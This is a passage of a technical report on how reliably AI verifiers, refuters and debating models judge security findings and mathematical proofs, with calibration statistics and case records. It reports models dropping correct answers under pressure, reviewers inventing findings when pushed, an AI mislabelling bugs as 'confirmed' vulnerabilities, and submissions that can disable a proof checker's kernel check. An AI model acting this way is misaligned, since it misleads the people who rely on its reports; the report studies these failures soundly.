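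The benefit depended on the type of bug. After the check, the system still flagged only one of the nine functions repaired for null-pointer errors, where the repair adds a visible test to the code. It still flagged all seven functions repaired for using memory after releasing it, where the repair can be a subtle change in the order of steps. Wang credits the verifier's different model family with catching mistakes that a same-family verifier would miss, but the comparison didn't include a same-family verifier.

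Half of the functions in this test were vulnerable. In a project where 10% of functions are vulnerable, the same error rates would give a precision of 11% without the verifier and 16% with it.

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in deliberately insecure practice applications. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, made ten runs with a verification stage and ten without. Median precision was 47.1% with the stage and 35.3% without it, but the ranges overlapped. The worst run with the stage had a precision of 29.4%, and the best run without it had 47.6%.

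The stage combines a model's verdicts with fixed rules for applying them, so a second experiment of 40 runs separated their effects. The rules alone rejected no false findings. With both parts active, the system kept 76 of 81 real findings (93.8%) but rejected only 22.6% of the false ones. Moutesidis had set a target in advance of showing with 95% confidence that the system keeps at least 90% of real findings. The system missed that target because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. One of the real findings it lost was an account takeover. The verifier could no longer find the passage it had to quote because the software had masked sensitive data in the evidence.

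A Claude Opus model supplied the labels for the second experiment, and a person has yet to do the planned check of them. Any mistakes that Opus shares with the verifier would make these figures look better than they should.

The next table applies these results to the 700 findings above, on the assumption that the pass rates would carry over.

| Verifier | Real findings passed | False findings passed | Likelihood ratio | A precision of 36% becomes |
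|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 72% |
| Wang | 100% | 66% | 1.5 | 47% |
| Moutesidis, both parts | 94% | 77% | 1.2 | 41% |
| Agreeable judges cited by Agarwal | 96% | more than 75% | below 1.3 | at most 42% |

A ratio of 1.2 would raise precision from 35.3% to only about 40%, so the rejections Moutesidis counted in the second experiment can't explain the whole gap between the two groups of runs in the first experiment.

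A verifier can attach a confidence to its verdict, but that confidence may be a poor guide to which checks to trust. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash check 999 programs that AI models had translated between systems for parallel computing. About 700 of them had compiled and run without reporting a failure. The verifier rejected 117 of these, or 17%. In 31 cases the program contained a placeholder instead of the real computation, in 28 it produced wrong numbers, and in 25 it skipped its own correctness check. A successful run is weak evidence that a translation is correct when the program can report success without doing the work.

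The verifier's median confidence was 0.95, and 79.3% of its verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 57 were below 0.8. Shen and colleagues suggest that people inspect the least confident verdicts first, which helps only if the mistakes are concentrated among those verdicts. The scoring rubric reserves scores of 0.95 and above for programs whose output shows explicit signs of success, such as the word "PASS", but gives no criteria for a confident rejection.

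### Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* records what refuters did in a real search for flaws, which covered seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, over 31 days. In its final form, the procedure puts each suspected flaw through four stages:

1. One agent argues that the flaw is real, while two others see only the claim and try to refute it. A single refutation based on the code removes the candidate.
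2. Two agents defend the candidate and three attack it. One attacker sees the full analysis, one sees only the claim, and a more capable model sees a summary.
3. An agent tests the flaw by running the software.
4. A model from another family criticises the finding from a short summary.

The refuters rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. On two targets that used the settled procedure, they rejected 25 of 30. Agarwal later estimated that the first stage removed 63% of the candidates and the second removed 42% of the rest. These estimates are rough, because they imply that about 37 candidates were left before the last stage, which reportedly removed about five more, yet 36 remained at the end.

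A high rejection rate doesn't show that the refuters were right. Rejecting 79% of candidates at random would give the same rate, and Agarwal didn't measure recall. If 5% of the 135 rejected candidates were real, the procedure discarded about seven real flaws. Agarwal also didn't test the procedure with individual stages removed, so the results don't show how much the adversarial instructions, the second model family and the running test each contributed. The rules also changed during the search, and a person could overrule the agents.

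Testing by running the code became compulsory after a false finding about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents agreed that it had a security flaw, including all ten dedicated reviewers, one of them a more capable model acting as arbiter. Another instance then compiled the library, ran three test cases and showed that the flaw didn't exist. The agents had all made the same wrong assumption about how the code behaves, and further argument had not exposed it.

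Refuters also erred unanimously in the other direction, rejecting a real flaw in an image-colour library because they thought nobody could trigger it in practice. An agent with a different task later showed that someone could, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

In the nine-judge study, Kohli found that unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. Agarwal's conclusion that unanimity "should not raise confidence by itself" is therefore too strong as a general rule. Agarwal's cases stand out because they went wrong, and there is no count of the unanimous verdicts that were right.

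Unanimous verdicts can still be mostly wrong when real flaws are rare. Suppose 1% of suspected flaws are real, and ten reviewers unanimously endorse 60% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. A unanimous endorsement then raises the chance that a flaw is real from 1% to 23%. That is strong evidence, but more than three in four of the unanimous endorsements are still wrong. The sensible next step is to run a test, since an eleventh reviewer with the same assumptions would add almost nothing.

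### Confidence during a debate

If the reviewer can answer the refuter, its confidence should fall when the refuter raises a good objection. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested something close to this. Ten models held 60 three-round debates on policy questions and privately estimated their chance of winning after every speech.

The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. The average stated chance was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by putting their own chance above 75%.

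Average confidence also rose when a model debated a copy of itself, from 64.1% to 75.2%, although the researchers told the model that its opponent was equally capable. In another version, the researchers also told the models that the odds were even. Average confidence then started at 50.0% but still ended at 57.1%.

Each model rated its chances just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so its latest arguments were still unanswered. This timing could explain some optimism on both sides, but it is unlikely to explain an average of 83%. The models were also rating their chance of winning from an assigned side, not the chance that a verdict was true.

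In Ji's debates, instances of GPT-5.5 acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert judged 1,950 claims with known labels from six datasets. Each gave a verdict and a confidence score, read the others' arguments, and then gave both again. The AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.535 to 0.606, so confidence predicted correctness slightly better after the second round, but still poorly. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

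The second confidence score had a correlation of 0.69 with the first but only 0.10 with whether the verdict was right. The instances mostly kept their initial confidence throughout the debate. Their second-round arguments also added little new, as one would expect from copies of one model reading the same evidence.

### Giving up right answers

The opposite problem appears when a model has to defend an answer it has already given. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the questions normally in a new session. When it was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. They told it only that the reasoning supported another choice, and put no further pressure on it.

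| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% |

Ten-sentence arguments were, on average, about as effective as one-sentence arguments. Telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. When the researchers swapped arguments between models, the model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in the results, and the source of the argument explained 12.0%. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have made the models steadier.

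These rates cover only answers that were right at the start. A reviewer that changes its verdict when challenged could still be useful if it did so far more often when it was wrong. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested open models on short factual questions, including ones they first got wrong. A bare "I think that's wrong" made models drop right answers but rarely made them correct wrong ones. The answers moved in response to a specific alternative, whether or not it was correct.

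Tran followed 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. A sentence retrieved from a document corrected 67% to 76% of such errors if it contained the answer. If it didn't, it corrected at most 12% under the main scoring method. A refuter is therefore more likely to correct a mistake if it supplies the missing fact, such as the line of code that rules out the bug, than if it only objects.

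Letting the model decline to answer was more informative than asking it again. It declined on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the answers that had stayed right, so it was about six times as likely to answer when it had been right as when it had been wrong. That likelihood ratio is better than either tested verifier achieved, but a system relying on this signal would discard most of the right answers, and the result comes from one small model on trivia questions.

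A model's stated confidence gives little warning that it has changed its answer. In tests on models that read images, *Geometric Parrots* (2026) found that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer, and that it then reported almost the same confidence in the new one. No model's average confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any condition. In Tran's conversations, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, whether its accuracy was flat or rising. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer often rose over the same turns, so the two measures of confidence often moved in opposite directions.

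A model can thus be stubborn in one setting and too quick to yield in another. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on tests of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, so they resisted changing it. But they also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, and more than its reliability justified. A debater defending an assigned side may mainly resist changing its answer, while a reviewer facing a critic may mainly give the criticism too much weight.

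Whether the original reviewer concedes is therefore a poor guide to whether a refutation is correct. A separate verifier can judge the refutation with no earlier answer to defend or abandon, and running a test can often settle the matter.

### When another round helps

Song measured the effect of continuing a review. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In the main variant, the reviewer then asked questions, a separate session answered as the author, and a new reviewer session looked for further errors.

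| Average per piece | One review | With questions and a second review | With an independent second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 2.64 | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| False findings | 5.23 | 8.47 | 9.70 |
| Precision | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Recall | 53% | 61% | 62% |

When the review included questions and answers, the second round's new findings included roughly one real error for every nine false ones. Song explains that the reviewer has already reported the easy errors by then, so it invents problems when asked for more. In a pilot, the reviewer also began to criticize the conversation instead of the material. In one case, three of its four new findings were complaints about the author's answers.

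Precision falls partly because Song counts a repeated description of the same error as a failure. With repeats left out, it still falls from 34% to 26% with questions and answers. The second round asked for new findings, so the result is a reason for caution about extra searching. If refuters can only remove findings, the risk is instead that they remove real ones.

Discussion among copies of one model can also replace right answers with popular ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, put ten copies of an open model through three rounds of debate on hard mathematics and science questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having copies revise their answers without seeing anyone else's, and it was no more accurate. Agreement within a team reached up to 90.1%, largely because copies adopted the majority's answer. In the worst case, on 32.3% of the questions,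 some copy had produced the right answer but the final vote discarded it. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement before it, and a system that counts votes should collect them before the instances read one another's arguments. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and no assigned roles, so larger models with separate roles may do better.

Restricting debate to doubtful verdicts can avoid some of the harm. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), models classified how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 verdicts and worsened 236. Debate clearly helped when the first model's confidence margin was below 0.6. When the margin was above 0.8, debate changed 49 verdicts, 62% of them for the worse, usually because a debater produced a plausible argument against a correct verdict. Limiting debate to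 the least certain cases cut the share of cases debated to 14%. This works only if the first model's confidence separates doubtful verdicts from safe ones, which it can't do if the model gives nearly every verdict a 95.

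## How checked verdicts fared against experts, maintainers and running code

After a verdict has survived every AI check, someone must still decide whether to act on it. Several organisations have published the results of this last step. Security firms tried to reproduce reported flaws, mathematicians graded proofs, and maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code, accepted or rejected bug reports. Other cases were settled when a program crashed or when software checked a proof line by line.

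These records rarely give a confidence score for each verdict, so they show precision but not whether more confident verdicts were right more often. Each record also covers only some of the cases, and the choice of cases can greatly change the result.

### Security firms check Anthropic's findings

In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to look for security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had listed 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They tried to reproduce each flaw and then reassessed its severity.

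Of the 1,752 flaws, 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 165 were not. Of the real flaws, 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating (62.4% of all 1,752), and the other 493 were less serious than the model had rated them. The model was therefore much better at judging whether a flaw existed than whether it was serious.

Nobody had checked the other 4,450 flaws. Anthropic applies the 62.4% rate from the checked flaws to all 6,202 and projects nearly 3,900 serious ones. This assumes that the checked flaws resemble the rest, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how the firms' cases were chosen. If only 40% of the unchecked flaws deserved their rating, the total number of serious flaws would be about 2,900.

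On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 suspected flaws of all severities by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed). Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, warning that some might be false positives.

"Confirmed" here includes flaws that someone had already reported and "won't fix" cases, where the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to address it, often because it lies outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project tries to prevent). The firms give their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws and responded to 3,635 of the reports. A response can be a rejection, so these counts don't show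 how many of the unpatched flaws the maintainers accepted.

### Withdrawn and duplicate entries

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Until it discloses a finding, the ledger shows little more than a hash, which is a code computed from the finding's details. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that nobody has changed those details.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger in September for the security company VulnCheck. Of the ledger's 2,736 entries, 202 were fixed, 245 were withdrawn and 2 were duplicates. Because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones, Garrity doubted the 91.4% true-positive rate that Anthropic was then reporting.

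The ledger gives that doubt little support. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry becomes "withdrawn" if Anthropic retracts the finding, if it repeats a known issue, or if an edit to its details gives it a new hash and a new entry. Only a retraction suggests that the finding was false. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries were false, they would make up 9% of the ledger, about what a true-positive rate of 91% implies. The number of fixes depends mostly on how fast maintainers work. The main gap in the evidence is the 2,096 entries that Anthropic had reported but nobody had yet marked as fixed, because some could be false without anyone having noticed.

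Duplicates have turned out to be the larger problem. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 duplicates in November, more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after finding that many of its reports repeated one another. Ten reports of one bug are roughly one piece of evidence about the model's precision, so if the reviewed findings contain many repeats, the 94.2% figure is less certain than a sample of 6,376 would suggest.

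### How serious the flaws were

Three sets of figures compare Claude's severity ratings with someone else's.

| Assessor | Findings compared | Claude rated high or critical | Assessor rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms, May | 1,752, including false ones | 100% | 62% |
| Maintainers, September | Ledger findings with a rating from both | 92% | 51% |
| Security firms, November | 1,868 on the ledger | 77% | 76% |

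In September, according to Garrity, maintainers gave a rating below "high" to at least 40% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical. In November, according to Anthropic's dashboard, the firms agreed with 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings and chose exactly the same level as Claude for 88% of all findings.

Much of the improvement since May probably comes from the choice of cases. The November comparison covers only findings that the firms had reviewed and Anthropic had put on its ledger, so findings the firms judged false should have dropped out. Anthropic also gives priority to reporting critical and high-severity flaws, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to be on the ledger. Claude's ratings may have improved too, but we can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributed. The top rating was still unreliable, as the firms agreed on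 170 of the 302 findings that Claude called critical.

A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, so the maintainers' figures mostly leave out findings that maintainers rejected or fixed quietly. Anthropic attributes part of the disagreement to project-specific severity rules that Claude doesn't have. This is plausible, but hard to test. Garrity (2026) points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives ratings without the metrics behind them, so nobody outside can trace where two assessors' judgments differed.

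### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer received a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of its code in May. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what became of it. The scan reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the remaining three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

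"Confirmed" meant that the model had checked its own work. Subagents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked every candidate against the source code before recording it. Rereading the code can show that a function behaves as described, but whether that behaviour is a flaw depends on the function's documented behaviour, and the model evidently missed this three times.

Five cases are a poor basis for a general rate, since the 95% interval around one in five runs from 4% to 62%. The scan's errors were mostly in its security claims. It also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with almost no false positives.

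Stenberg's later reports are similarly mixed. In June, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, that the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The 22 issues varied in severity, so one in 22 doesn't measure the precision of security claims.

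### Forty-five more

A larger test came in November. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of projects that sign up. By then Anthropic's earlier scans had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, of which it had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. VulnCheck observes that the new service shifts this review work to the maintainers.

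curl signed up. As Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts, the first automated email disclosed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, with a program or input to reproduce each. The curl team gave a verdict on all of them:

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
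| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have replaced correct code and introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

Precision is 11% if the claim is "this is a vulnerability" and 91% if the claim is "there is a problem here". Anthropic's 94.2% would be much closer to the second kind of figure, since it counts real bugs outside a project's threat model as valid. The two records therefore conflict much less than they appear to from the headline numbers. But a high true-positive rate is little help to a maintainer who has to decide what needs a security advisory.

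This record has an advantage over Anthropic's because every finding in the batch has a label. But curl had just raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats problems that are too unlikely to hurt anyone as plain bugs, so some of the 36 might have passed in the spring. The maintainers also knew where the reports came from, and each accepted vulnerability means more work for an already overloaded team, which could have affected their judgments. The change of standard is unlikely to explain everything, since about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% here.

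Labels collected too early would have overstated precision. On 9 November, VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by then. Counting the other 15 as accepted would have put precision at 44%, but curl eventually accepted only five of all 45 reports, or 11%.

In other entries in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the blog's archive, Stenberg writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that AI-written reports were typically accurate, if far too long. He says the models were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, and that human reporters have the same difficulty.

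### Unmarked findings and empty reports

Anthropic reports a far better result from internal use of its hosted review service, which examines nearly every change proposed at the company and verifies its findings before posting them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

Engineers leave a finding unmarked when they agree with it, but also when they ignore it, don't understand it, or make a harmless but unnecessary change to be safe. Setting aside good findings marked by mistake, the share marked incorrect is the share that are false multiplied by the chance that an engineer marks a false one. Suppose engineers mark 1% of findings. Then 2% of all findings are false if engineers mark half of the false ones, and 20% are false if they mark one in twenty. Changes of more than 1,000 lines get an average of 7.5 findings,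 so it would be surprising if engineers investigated them all and marked every false one.

The figure is still a useful sign that the reviewer rarely annoys people enough to complain. To turn it into an error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of unmarked findings. If 10 out of 200 proved false, the rate among unmarked findings would be about 5%, with an interval of 3% to 9%. The announcement doesn't describe such a check. It reports that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but that doesn't measure whether the comments were right.

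When an AI reviewer reports no bugs, it can mean that none remain or that the reviewer missed them. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system on the code. By the next day, before curl had finished reviewing the reports, Stenberg's public tally was 29 for AISLE and none for Mythos. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that six of AISLE's findings became CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

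AISLE sells this system and had a strong incentive to publicise a success, so the episode is weak evidence about which scanner is better on average. But it shows that an empty report can't count as a verified verdict that the code is safe. Such a report usually has no confidence score, and readers can't tell from it whether the reviewer examined a function and found it sound or never considered it.

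### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The most complete record of this kind in mathematics is from December 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave all 700 problems then marked as open to a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. The agent's verifier read each answer in ordinary mathematical prose and decided whether it might be correct. People then graded the answers that passed.

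| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the AI verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, found by the AI alone | 5 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The verifier's precision was 31.5% (interval 25% to 38%) when an answer only had to be mathematically correct, and 6.5% when it also had to address the question Erdős meant to ask. The team couldn't grade another 12 answers, for instance because the question was too open-ended.

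Two groups of mathematicians graded the answers. The first group, most of whom were not specialists in the problem's field, worked quickly and narrowed the answers to 27. Specialists then examined those 27 carefully and consulted outsiders where necessary. Most of the grades therefore come from the quicker reading, which the researchers admit may be noisier.

The 488 answers that the verifier didn't pass were not graded this way, so its recall and likelihood ratio are unknown. If 5% of them were correct, the verifier found 63 correct answers and missed about 24. Few of the 700 answers can have been correct, so even a fairly good verifier would have passed many wrong ones, as the base-rate calculation for refuters showed.

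Another 50 answers were valid but didn't solve the intended problem. Some problem statements contained transcription errors or left out a condition that Erdős had in mind, which often made the problem trivial. More often, the agent chose the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the website's conventions. For problem 75, the website had copied Erdős's paper accurately and the agent solved a nontrivial problem, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

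The last stage, checking whether the solutions were already in the literature, took the longest, and even a verifier that judged every proof correctly would not have helped with it. This check cut the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five, and the researchers think someone may have already known these five too.

### How far later results overtake the 2025 figure

AI's ability to solve such problems has improved greatly. Feng and colleagues judged that none of their five new solutions would merit a research paper. By August 2026, AI had solved several problems famous in their fields, including the unit distance conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls these solutions a watershed for AI in mathematical research. A stronger solver produces more correct answers, which would raise the precision of even an unchanged verifier. The 68.5% error rate, measured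 on one agent in one week, is therefore not a reliable estimate for current systems.

The later records use something other than the 2025 verifier, so their figures don't measure the same thing. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all still open in August 2026. They required every solution to be a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five.

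Here nobody had to sort correct proofs from flawed ones. In the main run, GPT-6 Astra's other attempts ended without a proof that the checker accepted, whereas the 2025 agent had given people 137 flawed answers. Requiring a Lean proof lowers recall, since a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on a standard result that Lean's library lacks.

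Adamczewski and Bloom describe another recent test, *First Proof*, in which human referees judged the proofs. Its organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, with two or three experts per submission, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This result measures how well the systems solve problems, but not how well an AI verifier would have predicted the referees' grades, which is the measurement needed to update the 2025 figure.

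### Proofs that a program has checked

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a program called Comparator decides whether a proof counts. It compiles the submission in isolation and accepts it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The theorem is identical to the trusted statement of the conjecture.
- Every definition the statement depends on is unchanged, so a model can't redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial.
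- The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks logical steps, accepts the whole proof when it runs through it again from scratch.

Some of these conditions guard against deliberate cheating. For example, a submission can contain an instruction that turns off the kernel check, so Comparator ignores the model's own compilation and repeats the check. A user who trusts the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment can then be almost certain that the argument's logic is correct, and more reviewers would not add to that confidence.

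A formal proof checker does not test whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which ran a formal proof search on 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. All nine proofs were valid, but the statements came from seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, the search had settled a variant of the question. For another, the answer depended on what "density" meant. The agent disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under a second, while a third remains open.

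Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom did this by choosing among existing formal statements or reviewing new ones written by an automated process. Where a problem had several versions, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit. These are one expert's judgements, and a proof checker would not detect any mistakes in them. But they are much easier to check than a proof, because a statement may take a few lines and a proof may take thousands.

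A missing proof is weak evidence that a conjecture is false. The model may have reached its spending limit, or the conjecture may be true but very hard to prove. In principle, the conjecture could also be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. Only a proof of the negation shows that the conjecture is false, and *FrontierMath Erdős* accepts those proofs too. For example, GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, which Erdős and two colleagues had suspected was true.

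### Judging a crash

In software, the nearest equivalent to an accepted proof is a crash, but a crash needs more interpretation. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 344 tasks based on known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. The agent saw the source code and the type of flaw, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. Grading was difficult because such programs have many bugs, and an input can cause a genuine crash through a different bug from the one in the task.

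The researchers ran each input on three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, one with the flaw fixed, and the latest one with all later fixes. A model judge then read the outputs and decided whether the crash came from the right flaw. Six combinations of agent and model produced a total of 464 true successes. The judge accepted 451 of these and wrongly accepted 4 failures, for a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%.

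Simpler rules did much worse. The next table covers the 137 Linux tasks attempted by GPT-5.5, which solved 106 of them.

| Rule for accepting an input | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the vulnerable version | 116 | 10 | 0 | 91% | 100% |
| Crash in the vulnerable version, clean exit in the fixed one | 52 | 2 | 56 | 96% | 47% |
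| Model judge with output from all three versions | 102 | 3 | 7 | 97% | 93% |

The second rule fails when the input still breaks the fixed version for another reason, though the rule seems sensible and popular benchmarks use versions of it. In one Linux case, the input triggered the right flaw, but the fixed version crashed from a closely related bug that the patch had not fixed. The latest version handled the input properly, which gave the judge enough evidence to reach a verdict.

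The crash-only rule can overstate the success of agents that try many things. On one browser engine, Claude Opus 4.6 caused crashes in 42 tasks but hit the right flaw in 23. The judge made no errors on either browser engine, because the crash reports there give the exact file and line. All its mistakes were on Linux, where the evidence is less precise. The judge accepted three of the ten wrong crashes in the table.

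These results are much better than those of verifiers that only read code, but the task was also easier in one respect. The judge was told which files, type of flaw and kind of error to look for, so it was matching evidence to a known answer. A model judging a newly reported flaw has no such answer to work from. Lee and colleagues also set the correct labels themselves, in a manual review that corrected the judge's verdicts. If the reviewers could see those verdicts, the labels may be biased towards them.

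Even perfect attribution doesn't settle whether a bug is a security problem. A test can show that a sequence of calls makes a program misbehave, but not that anyone would use that sequence, that an attacker could reach it, or that the project promised to handle it. Stenberg complains of AI-generated reports that combine options in ways no real application is likely to use. All 45 findings that OSS Scanner sent to the curl project came with a way to reproduce them, but the project classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

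## Recalibrating scores and setting the threshold for acceptance

Most findings never get a decisive test, so someone has to decide from the score whether to report them. That decision needs a probability that matches how often such findings are right, and a threshold for reporting them. The probability comes from verdicts already labelled right or wrong, and the threshold depends on how much harm it does to report a false finding compared with leaving out a true one.

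### Turning scores into probabilities

The simplest correction is a lookup table that replaces each score with the share of labelled findings at that score that were real. In the invented set of 1,000 findings, 95 becomes 45%, 85 becomes 25%, 70 becomes 17.5% and 50 becomes 10%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.472 to 0.193, just below the constant forecast's 0.21. But it doesn't change the ranking of the findings, so no threshold on this score alone can give a precision above 45%.

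Each row of the table needs its own labels. Estimating the share of real findings at a given score to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 labels if about half are real, and about 35 if about 10% are. With only 100 labels in total, the row for a score of 50 would depend on about ten findings, and one real finding in ten is consistent with a true share anywhere from 2% to 40%. Such sampling errors would add about 0.007 to the Brier score on new findings, or 40% of the table's advantage over the constant forecast.

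*Platt scaling*, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits a smooth curve to all the labels at once:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × L + b)), where L = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Here s is the score written as a fraction, and a and b are the two numbers to fit. For the 1,000 findings, the best fit is a = 0.67 and b = −2.20. This turns the four scores into 45%, 26%, 16% and 10%, close to the values in the table. With 100 labels, the curve nearly halves the uncertainty about a score of 50, because the fit also uses the labels for the other scores. It hardly reduces the uncertainty about a score of 95, which already has 40 labels. The curve can't fit a score that breaks the pattern, such as an 85 that the model writes whenever it can't judge a finding. Scores of 0 and 100 make L infinite, so the analyst has to raise the 0s and lower the 100s slightly first.

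*Temperature scaling* fits only a and sets b to zero. It needs very few labels, but it leaves a score of 50 at 50% and can't move any other score from one side of 50% to the other. Every score in the example is 50 or higher, while only 30% of the findings are real. At best, temperature scaling could flatten all the scores to 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It starts from the observed share of real findings at each score and merges neighbouring scores when the higher score has the lower share. If 25 of 100 findings scored 50 were real, but only 40 of 200 scored 70, both scores would get 65 ÷ 300, or 21.7%. The method suits models that use many different scores, but it usually needs more labels than Platt scaling. The shares in the lookup table already rise with the score, so isotonic regression would leave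 them unchanged.

With any method, the analyst has to keep some labels out of the fit and use them to test it. Fitting a separate table for each common kind of finding can improve the ranking, because a crash scored 70 may then rank above a style complaint scored 85.

### The threshold that follows from costs

Suppose that reporting a real finding brings a benefit B, compared with saying nothing, and reporting a false one costs C. If a finding has probability p of being real, reporting it pays on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

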